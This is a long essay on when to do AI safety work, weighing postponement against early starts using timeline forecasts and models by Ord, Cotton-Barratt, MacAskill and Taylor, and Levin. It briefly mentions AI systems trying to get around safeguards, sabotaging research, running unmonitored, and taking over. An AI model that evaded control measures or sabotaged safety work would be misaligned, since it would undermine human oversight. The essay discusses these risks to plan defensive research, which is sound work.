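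Safety researchers face the same choice about their own projects. Much experimental work, such as studying what happens inside a model or detecting when its internal workings look abnormal, seems well suited to automation. Researchers have good reason to leave such work until AI systems can do it much faster, unless people need the results to use the first such systems safely. For example, work on catching sabotage by AI systems that do research may be easy to automate, but a company needs the results before it trusts such a system to do that work.

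A researcher who accepts this argument can still work on practical methods for using early systems safely. One example is control evaluations, described by the safety group Redwood Research, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. The researcher could also do work that later safety research will depend on but that AI will be slow to take over. For example, it may be hard to get AI to decide what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Once people have settled on a definition, AI could safely search for explanations that meet it.

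There are two reasons not to abandon work that looks easy to automate. First, conceptual work is hard to do without experiments, so a researcher may need to run some now even if AI could run them more easily later. These experiments would probably be fewer and different, since they would be there to support the ideas. Second, forecasts of which research AI will automate first are unreliable, so a researcher who isn't confident in them should move only some effort away from that work.

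The argument for postponing research also assumes that early results and later AI labour add up. Gietelink Oldenziel calls this the additive model in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In this model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, and all that matters is whether people and AI together do enough of it. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI systems, much as a supervisor directs graduate students. The better people understand the subject, the more useful research they get from the same AI labour.

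Work done now is worth much more in the multiplicative model than in the additive one. Suppose, for illustration, that people have done 100 units of safety research by the time the danger is close, and AI then does 10,000. In the additive model, one more unit of human research raises the total by about 0.01%. In the multiplicative model, if output is proportional to human understanding and the extra unit raises that understanding from 100 to 101, total output rises by 1%, a hundred times as much. Contrary to the redundancy objection, early work in the multiplicative model becomes more valuable as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

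One respondent to Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that human supervision would limit research for long. They expected the main limit to be that companies can't oversee their most powerful models well enough to use them safely. They concluded that a researcher who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on oversight, which would also help with everyone else's problems. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody has a scientific way to tell whether better oversight keeps the chance of catastrophe the same when a company moves to a stronger model, and that finding one would take the kind of basic research the respondent wanted to postpone. The respondent answered that a company could go by whether its safety team is as worried about moving to the stronger model with better oversight as about keeping the weaker one.

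They disagree about what will be scarce, but neither calls for simply waiting. The reply recommends working on three kinds of problem before AI takes over most research: those that people must solve to use AI researchers safely; those where AI will do little to speed up progress, such as policy; and those that a few years of effort could turn into problems AI can handle.

Recent tests give some support to the multiplicative model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR researchers scored new evaluations designed by AI models and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So in late 2026, someone who knows the subject still has to judge which research is worth having. The additive model could still prove right if AI judgement improves enough before the critical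 period.

### When to wait

Forethought takes a position between these views. It expects AI to make some current work obsolete, and suggests that people work on something else for now if a job can realistically be done later with little effort. But it also recommends using AI for a task slightly before this seems worthwhile, to learn how to automate it.

Waiting makes the most sense for work that a later model can finish alone and that people can check easily, such as polishing a forecasting tool's interface. It is a poor way to get officials to trust the forecasts, because that takes a record of past predictions, which a better model can't create after the fact.

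Waiting also makes sense only if the tools are not needed before the later model can build them. If the first AI able to build a monitoring system in a week is also the first AI that needs monitoring, a company that waits will have to run that AI unmonitored for at least that week. The unmonitored period may be longer if the company then has to test the system and train staff to use it.

Somebody also has to do the work later. Another reader of Centauri Dreams observed that deciding to leave for the stars in a few centuries is the same as deciding to do nothing, since the people alive then will make their own choice. A safety team that postpones a tool for two years has a similar problem if AI companies decide how most AI labour is used. The tool may be easy to build by then and still have nobody to build it, so the team should set aside money and computing power before it turns to other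 work.

Finally, waiting is better only if AI keeps improving at roughly the expected rate. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the waiting rule to scientific computing, cautions that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Kennedy notes that if growth rates change, it may turn out that voyagers should have left earlier. If AI progress stalls, a team that started now will have a partly built tool, while a team that waited will still have the whole job to do, with a model not much better than the one it had.

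## How to divide effort across early and late timelines

A team that decides to start now still has to choose which date to prepare for. A scaffold built for today's models may help only if the danger comes within a year or two, whereas a treaty-verification system may not be ready until the 2030s. Preparing only for the most likely date can leave out most of the possibilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in early 2026 gave a 35% chance that AI would first match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the next US presidential term, more than for any other term. A plan made only for that term would not cover the 28% chance that such AI comes during the current term or the 37% chance that it comes after the next one.

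*Hedging* means spending some effort on dates other than the most likely one. The effort a date deserves depends on its probability and on how much the work could achieve if that date turned out to be correct.

### Which work gains from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for Oxford's Global Priorities Project, Ord asked when an hour of work does most to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse.

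Ord's main reason for leaving work until later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another danger was worse, that a different part of AI safety mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work easy. Ord was writing about research in general, but the last two possibilities are the redundancy objection.

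Other effects favour starting early. If people are heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more than a late one (Ord calls this course setting). Self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. The same is true of growth, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have serial depth, meaning that their stages have to be done in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

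Ord guessed that research on particular dangers done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended weighting the first decade towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more research on particular dangers in later decades. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a danger is real, to win academic respect for the subject and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract.

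Ord's advice was for a long wait, based on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, then about 25 years away. The recommended decade is now over, and Ord's midpoint for transformative AI, 2038, is about twelve years away. By the same reasoning, the case for direct work is stronger today than in 2014.

The case for starting early differs between safety tools. A scaffold that fixes one fault in one model is direct work, and nearsightedness counts against building it early. A research assistant does direct work but also raises the output of everyone who uses it, so it has some of the advantages of self-improvement. A verification system has serial depth, because governments have to test the hardware and come to trust it before they can negotiate over its use.

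### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared a little extra safety work aimed at early AI with a little extra aimed at late AI. It defined "early" as roughly human-level general AI arriving within 20 years (by 2035), and "late" as it arriving in 20 to 70 years.

The value of extra work on either problem is the probability that people will face the problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt started from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, since it might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. When the difficulty is this uncertain, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single researcher-year is worth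 ten times as much in the smaller field. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, r, and one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r.

Some of today's work will also turn out to be irrelevant, because it addresses a kind of AI that nobody builds. If n is the relevance of work done now, and the subscripts E and L stand for early and late AI, the comparison is

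value of early work / value of late work = (p_E / p_L) × (n_E / n_L) × (r_L / r_E)

The resource term is inverted because extra work is worth less where there is already more of it. The probability term favours late AI if late AI is more likely. The other two terms usually favour early AI, because people can see more clearly what will help if AI comes early, and fewer of them will have time to work on it.

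Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The last row of the table belongs to Cotton-Barratt's second model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

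With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work aimed at early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The second model assumes instead that the field grows exponentially and that today's work adds to that growth. If someone raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher in 2030 or 2060. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whenever the danger comes, so total future resources drop out of the calculation. The value of a unit of work now depends on the percentage it adds today, which depends only on how much work people have already done. The relevance term also drops out, which leaves 0.22 × 3,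 or about 0.66. Extra work aimed at late AI is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work aimed at early AI in this model.

The models differ on whether early effort brings in more effort later. Cotton-Barratt chose them to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work for late AI should aim mainly to attract more people. He also concluded that neither work for early AI nor work for late AI is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity for one is often better than an ordinary opportunity for the other.

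These results are based on very few estimates, which differ widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. As far as the paper shows, nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt also warned that the results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of resources instead, a tenfold difference in resources would make early work only about 3.2 times as valuable per unit, rather than ten times. The first model would then give 1.04, almost a tie.

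The probability term has changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is equally likely to come before or after 2035 would put that term at 1. If the other medians stayed the same, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour early AI. The other terms have probably changed too, since many more people now work on AI safety, but no newer estimates of them exist in the same form.

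### What a slow project loses

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recently calculated how much value a book keeps when transformative AI might arrive before the book has an effect. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and find enough readers to have a real effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. For any slow project, the share kept is one minus the chance that the danger comes before the project has its effect.

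A project that loses a fifth of its value is often still a person's best option, because the best option may be several times better than the next. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Ord mentions AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found when the two met ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners.

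The 80% figure accounts only for the risk of finishing too late. Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that this can favour quick projects by more than the risk of lateness does. Slow projects must also suit a future world that is hard to predict. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and the public may be much angrier about AI. A verification system designed around today's chips and officials could be unsuitable by then, even if it is ready on time.

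In July 2026 Ord added that a plan that minimises regret can differ from one that maximises impact. People can easily imagine feeling foolish if AI arrived four years into their five-year project, but that feeling wouldn't show that they had chosen wrongly.

Suppose a quick project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late, while a slow project does none if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Choosing the slow project could mean missing out on 10 units, but choosing the quick one could mean missing out on only 4, so a person who wants to minimize their worst possible regret will choose the quick project. But if the chance of early AI is 20%, the slow project does more good on average, at 3.2 units compared with 2 for the quick one.

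The fear of regret can also push people the other way, and in 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it was keeping them from preparing for AI that arrives early. Someone who works for twenty years on a danger with a 1% chance of arriving in that time has a 99% chance of looking as if they should have known better.

### Where a unit of effort does more

*Leverage* is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a given timeline is correct. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares leverage across timelines in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

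The usual argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that safety work is more neglected in them. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, governments will have had little time to prepare, and the few people already working on safety will do most of the work. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) adds that the near future is easier to predict. People know roughly which companies will build the AI, what methods they will use and which government will be in power. If there is a long slump in AI and the methods change, it may be much harder to tell how work done today would help.

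Delaney also argues that a team that prepares for early AI has time to make a new plan if AI arrives late, while a team that prepares for late AI has no such time if AI arrives early. Some people who favour short timelines add that their work usually stays useful if AI takes longer, because it trains researchers and builds organisations. This argument is weaker for projects that need many steps done in sequence. A team can't spend eight years on quick projects and then build a movement, or a government's trust, in the last few months.

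A longer timeline lets people build up resources before the critical period. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which has funded much of AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Nine years of growth at those rates would make it between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large by the end of 2035. They also expect that if the timeline is long, AI will improve more slowly once research is automated. Safety organisations might then have longer to hire large numbers of AI workers that are about as capable as people but still under control. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so fewer good opportunities might be left.

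MacAskill and Taylor's main addition is the value of the future that a safety effort preserves. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if people would then handle the future well. To estimate this value, each of them multiplied four probabilities, all assuming that AI does not take over: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough of the people in power have good values, and that humanity then reflects and bargains well enough to act on those values.

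| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The estimates differ greatly in size, but both are highest for 2035. A sudden transition in 2027 makes it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045 an authoritarian government, most likely China's, has a better chance of leading AI development. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still the best of the three dates.)

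Suppose a person could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. Leaving aside how likely each date is, preparing for 2027 instead is better only if it would lower the risk in that case by at least 1.29 points by Taylor's figures, or 1.54 by MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill think well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet this threshold. They are more doubtful about funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better, they tentatively favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because people are more likely to avoid an AI takeover in those cases.

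MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking with a slightly different model or on a different day. They put less weight on the ranking than on the idea that people should count the value of the future at all.

Delaney gives two further arguments that depend on how dangerous AI is overall. People who think catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to lie in unusually short timelines, so they should prepare for those. People who think catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AI comes late, so they should work on improving its chances in that case. Both arguments follow from a model in which the chance of success rises with effort along a logistic curve. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and small when p is close to 0 or 1.

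Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI comes early and 2% if it comes late. Effort then has about eight times as much leverage if AI comes early. If the chances are instead 99% and 80%, effort has about sixteen times as much leverage if AI comes late. Early AI is more dangerous in both cases, but the first case favors putting effort into early timelines and the second favors late ones.

Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every possible date.

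### Weighting dates by leverage

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, weighs every date in *Timelines to what?* (Multiplier, June 2026). He starts by arguing that people need to know when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI will reach some capability, which is what they usually ask. Some of these decisions may come before AI research is fully automated, and others well after.

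Levin takes the weights from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the importance of all such decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. These dates are later than Greenblatt's capability forecasts, which Levin gives as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Levin then multiplies each weight by a guess about leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

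| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest. Levin illustrates the effect with someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036, but they would do no policy work while studying. If they plan for a single date at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it are equally good, because five years at 1.4 times the ordinary level equal seven years at the ordinary level.

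With Greenblatt's weights, the person who skips the degree affects 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. The graduate misses the first period and scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so getting the degree is better. If work in the first period has three times the leverage, skipping the degree scores 90 and getting it still scores 63. Skipping it is better whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

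Levin took the multipliers from the median answers to an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question. Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, and thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones.

### Hedging as a community

A person who divides their week by Levin's percentages, with 44% for early AI and 13% for the distant future, may do nothing well. In July 2026 Ord argued that a community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while its members specialise. In Ord's example of a town beside a volcano, some people can write an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year, while others build earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years.

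Delaney thinks employees of leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, contrasting a new graduate with a senior official.

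The right division for a whole community also depends on what help will arrive later. Suppose a community has B units of effort to spend now, and the chance that AI comes early is p. It spends x units on early AI and the rest on late AI. If AI comes late, another R units will become available in time. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, and equal stakes in both cases, the community should choose x to maximise

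p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(B − x + R)

The solution is x = p(B + R), up to a maximum of B. If early AI has a 20% chance and no further help will come, 20% of today's effort should go to early AI. That share rises to 40% if later help will equal today's effort, and to 100% if later help will be four times today's effort. All of today's effort can go to early AI even though late AI is four times as likely, because people who arrive later can prepare only for late AI.

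The formula treats a unit of later effort as a full substitute for a unit spent now. That may be true of experiments on new models, but it isn't true of work whose steps must be done in sequence. If a verification system needs five years of testing and diplomacy, more money later can't make up for a late start. Some of today's effort should therefore go to such projects, even if much more effort will be available later.

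The leverage of work on early AI also falls as more people do it. The work is valuable partly because few people do it, so each person who joins makes the next person's contribution less valuable. Levin's factor of three would therefore be too high for a community that had already shifted its effort toward early AI.

It isn't clear how far the AI safety community has shifted. Levin suspects that its current division of effort is close to what the leverage-weighted figures imply. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early AI, but that people working on AI safety already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, sees the reverse, at least among non-technical staff, and says most of them are not doing anything likely to produce benefits within 6 to 12 months. Delaney suggests analysing how the community actually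 divides its effort, which might settle part of this disagreement.

### A six-month tool or a five-year tool

Suppose a team starts work in January 2027 and has money for one of two equally expensive tools. The first is a scaffold that helps safety researchers catch deception in current models. It takes six months to build, and better models will make it obsolete by the end of 2028. The second is a treaty-verification system, which takes five years to build and stays useful after that. Suppose also that either tool would do the same amount of good if it is finished and not yet obsolete when the danger comes.

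With Ord's probabilities, the verification system is ready in time in about 80% of cases. The scaffold will almost certainly be finished before the danger arrives, but it will probably be obsolete by then. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so the scaffold matters in at most about 10% of cases, and the verification system is worth eight times as much.

Other forecasters would reverse this. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. On Kokotajlo's figure, the scaffold is the better choice, since the verification system can matter in less than half of cases. On Erdil's, the verification system could be worth up to four times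 as much, though less if there is a large chance of such AI between 2029 and 2032. (How well such forecasts have done in the past is a separate matter.)

Levin's weights give a different comparison. The scaffold can affect decisions before 2029, and the verification system can affect decisions from 2033 (2032 is left out to fit Levin's periods). Without leverage, the verification system scores 60 and the scaffold scores 15. With leverage, the scaffold scores 45 and the verification system scores 33. If the multiplier for decisions after 2036 stays at one third, the scaffold scores higher only when the multiplier for decisions before 2029 is above 2.2.

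Cotton-Barratt's first model can also compare the tools if "early" means the next five years. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of early AI makes the probability ratio 0.25, and the median relevance ratio is 1.5. The scaffold is the better choice if work on late AI will receive more than about 2.7 times as many resources as work on early AI. If the safety field did the same amount of work every year, it would do 2.4 times as much by 2038 as in the next five years, and the verification system would be slightly better. If its work grew by 10% a year, the ratio would be 3.5, and at 25% it would be 6.6. The scaffold would be better in both cases.

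| Assumptions | Value of the scaffold relative to the verification system |
|---|---|
| Ord's probabilities, no leverage | at most 0.13 |
| Kokotajlo's probability, no leverage | more than 1 |
| Levin's decision weights, no leverage | 0.25 |
| Levin's decision weights with leverage | 1.35 |
| Cotton-Barratt's first model, field grows 10% a year | 1.3 |
| Cotton-Barratt's first model, equal resources for both tools | 0.4 |
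| Cotton-Barratt's growth model | 0.75 |

For a team that accepts Ord's probabilities, the answer depends on how much work other people will do later. The resource ratio expresses the redundancy objection as a matter of degree. If many governments and companies will work on verification in the 2030s, the team's own system adds little, and it should build the scaffold. But growth of the whole safety field is a poor guide to this, because the field could become seven times as large without anyone building a verification system. If the verification system will attract no more work than the scaffold, the ratio is 1 and the verification system is worth more than twice as much as the scaffold.

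The assumption that both tools do the same amount of good may matter as much as any of these. If a working verification system would do three times as much good as the scaffold, it would be the better choice under both versions of Levin's weights and all three versions of Cotton-Barratt's model. For someone who was 90% sure that the danger would come before 2029, it would have to do at least nine times as much good.

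Jurkovic's view is close to this, with a median estimate of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. But that date assumes that nobody slows AI down, and Jurkovic mainly recommends pressing AI companies and governments for a pause or something close to it. If they agreed to one that lasted for years, there would be time to develop a verification system, and someone would need it to check that they were complying.

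## What forecasts show about timeline errors and the order of automation

Whether a team should build a scaffold that takes six months or a verification system that takes five years depends partly on whose forecast it believes. Forecasters have sometimes moved their dates by more than a year within a few months, and many safety tools take less than a year to build.

### How far the dates have moved

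Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, once put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how that forecast fell to about five years within a five-year period. The two predicted dates are about 40 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by 20 years or more.

Ord also reports surveys of thousands of AI researchers who had presented work at leading conferences. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about 30%, but the 80% ranges of the combined forecasts still ran from years to centuries.

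Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts both later and earlier. A few years ago his median date for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay on the scenario he helped write, his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. He also forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median for this was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 three months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, made a larger change between April and November 2025, when he moved his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2031 to 2035.

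Many other people changed their forecasts in the same year. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) summarises an explanation by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his account, timelines shortened in early 2025 because OpenAI's first reasoning models impressed researchers, but by the second half of the year they were longer than before those models appeared. By then researchers had found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, was extremely inefficient for the largest models, and models still couldn't learn continually as people do.

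Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder moved by more than a year in three months. A team that started a one-year project to build a tool in January 2026 would have seen the forecast move by more than the project's length before the work was half done. Lifland's forecast moved by four years in seven months, which is almost the length of a five-year project.

Forecasters can be right to change a forecast when the evidence changes, so comparing forecasts with what happened is a better test of their accuracy. Todd (2026) made this comparison for 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic,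 and only slightly. Assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

A forecast can also look worse after two months than after ten. In mid-January, the best model METR had measured could do five-hour software tasks about half the time, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% range of roughly 15 to 40. By early March, METR had put a newer model at about 12 hours, though anything from 5 to 66 was plausible, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to Cotra's original median. They used newer and harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

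*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The group had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November describes growth in the length of tasks that models can do, mostly in software. It doesn't give a date for dangerous AI, and differences in the rate matter much more over five years than over one. If task length starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches almost seven working weeks after one year. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, it reaches just over two working weeks. After five years, task length would be about 1,400 working years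 at the faster rate and about five at the slower one.

The measured rate also depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure, about 110 days, is close to the estimate before that change. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam argues that this is a reason to distrust early dates, because automatically scored benchmarks tend to leave out the messy parts of a job.

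The AI Futures Project once relied on time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive. By August it preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence.

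Three months later the group changed its mind, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report that AI itself was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

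All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. The authors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

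Their August forecasts covered a wide range of outcomes, but even the most aggressive one gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November. Either that range was too narrow or the new estimate is too high. An overall acceleration of 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, would have fit the earlier forecasts much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Even starting from the 1.7x estimate, the forecasters' methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Their main model, restricted to runs that match that estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

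Other forecasters put the dates later or were less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of a less demanding milestone before 2028. He called it "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can. Ord's median for transformative AI is still 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. One of Ord's reasons is that AI may master today's benchmarks and still lack some ability that nobody has tested. The Metaculus community's forecast was also very broad when Ord reproduced it in early 2026.

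A team that starts work now will finish a tool that takes one year to build around the end of 2027, and one that takes five years around the end of 2031. The table shows the chance that each forecaster's milestone comes before the tool is finished. Where a forecaster gave no figure for 2031, the chance must be at least as high as for 2027.

| Forecast | Milestone | Before the end of 2027 | Before the end of 2031 |
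|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | under 10% | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% to 28% | over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% | at least 35% to 65% |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | about 65% | at least 65% |

If the danger begins at these milestones, the forecasters disagree about whether the threat to the one-year tool is lateness or redundancy. On Ord's figures, it will almost certainly arrive in time, but there is an even chance that more than ten years will then pass before anyone needs it, which is ample time for it to become redundant. On the figures of Lifland and colleagues, it is about as likely to be late as in time. The five-year tool has a four-in-five chance of arriving in time on Ord's figures and a less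 than even chance on the others, except those of the most cautious AI Futures author, whose forecast for 2031 could put the chance above or below one half.

The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as they technically can. If governments agreed on a pause that exempted safety tools, the danger would come later but the tools would stay on schedule, whereas an ordinary slowdown would delay both.

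### Which research speeds up first

These forecasts estimate when the danger will arrive, but the value of speeding up a safety tool depends on the gap between that date and the tool's arrival. For an automated safety researcher, that gap depends heavily on whether AI speeds up safety research or capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which comes first. Its author, whom commenters call Jan, spent about a week on it. He wrote it no earlier than October 2025, when Anthropic released one of the models he used to help with the ratings.

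Jan imagines two futures. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but doesn't speed up alignment research by a similar amount until 2032. In the other, the order is reversed, and researchers solve important safety problems before they urgently need the solutions. If the critical period begins when capabilities research speeds up, the gap for automated safety research is plus two years in the first future and minus two in the second.

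To judge which is more likely, Jan compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research and asked in what order they would become ten times faster than today. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers for areas that AI should speed up more easily. He then combined the ratings, weighting each factor by how much he thought it mattered.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
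|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Scaffolds for agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Training after the initial stage | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better algorithms for initial training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

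Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people find hard to judge. Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is initial training, where progress depends heavily on computing power, so extra AI labour helps less.

Jan's own ratings count for five eighths of the final figures, and ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT count for three eighths. Each chatbot rated every area on every factor. Before choosing his numbers, Jan skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on daily work in each area. For data, he also considered how many papers Google Scholar listed, and for insight, he had a small Claude model rate ten papers per area.

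Averaging his ratings within each group shows where the difference comes from.

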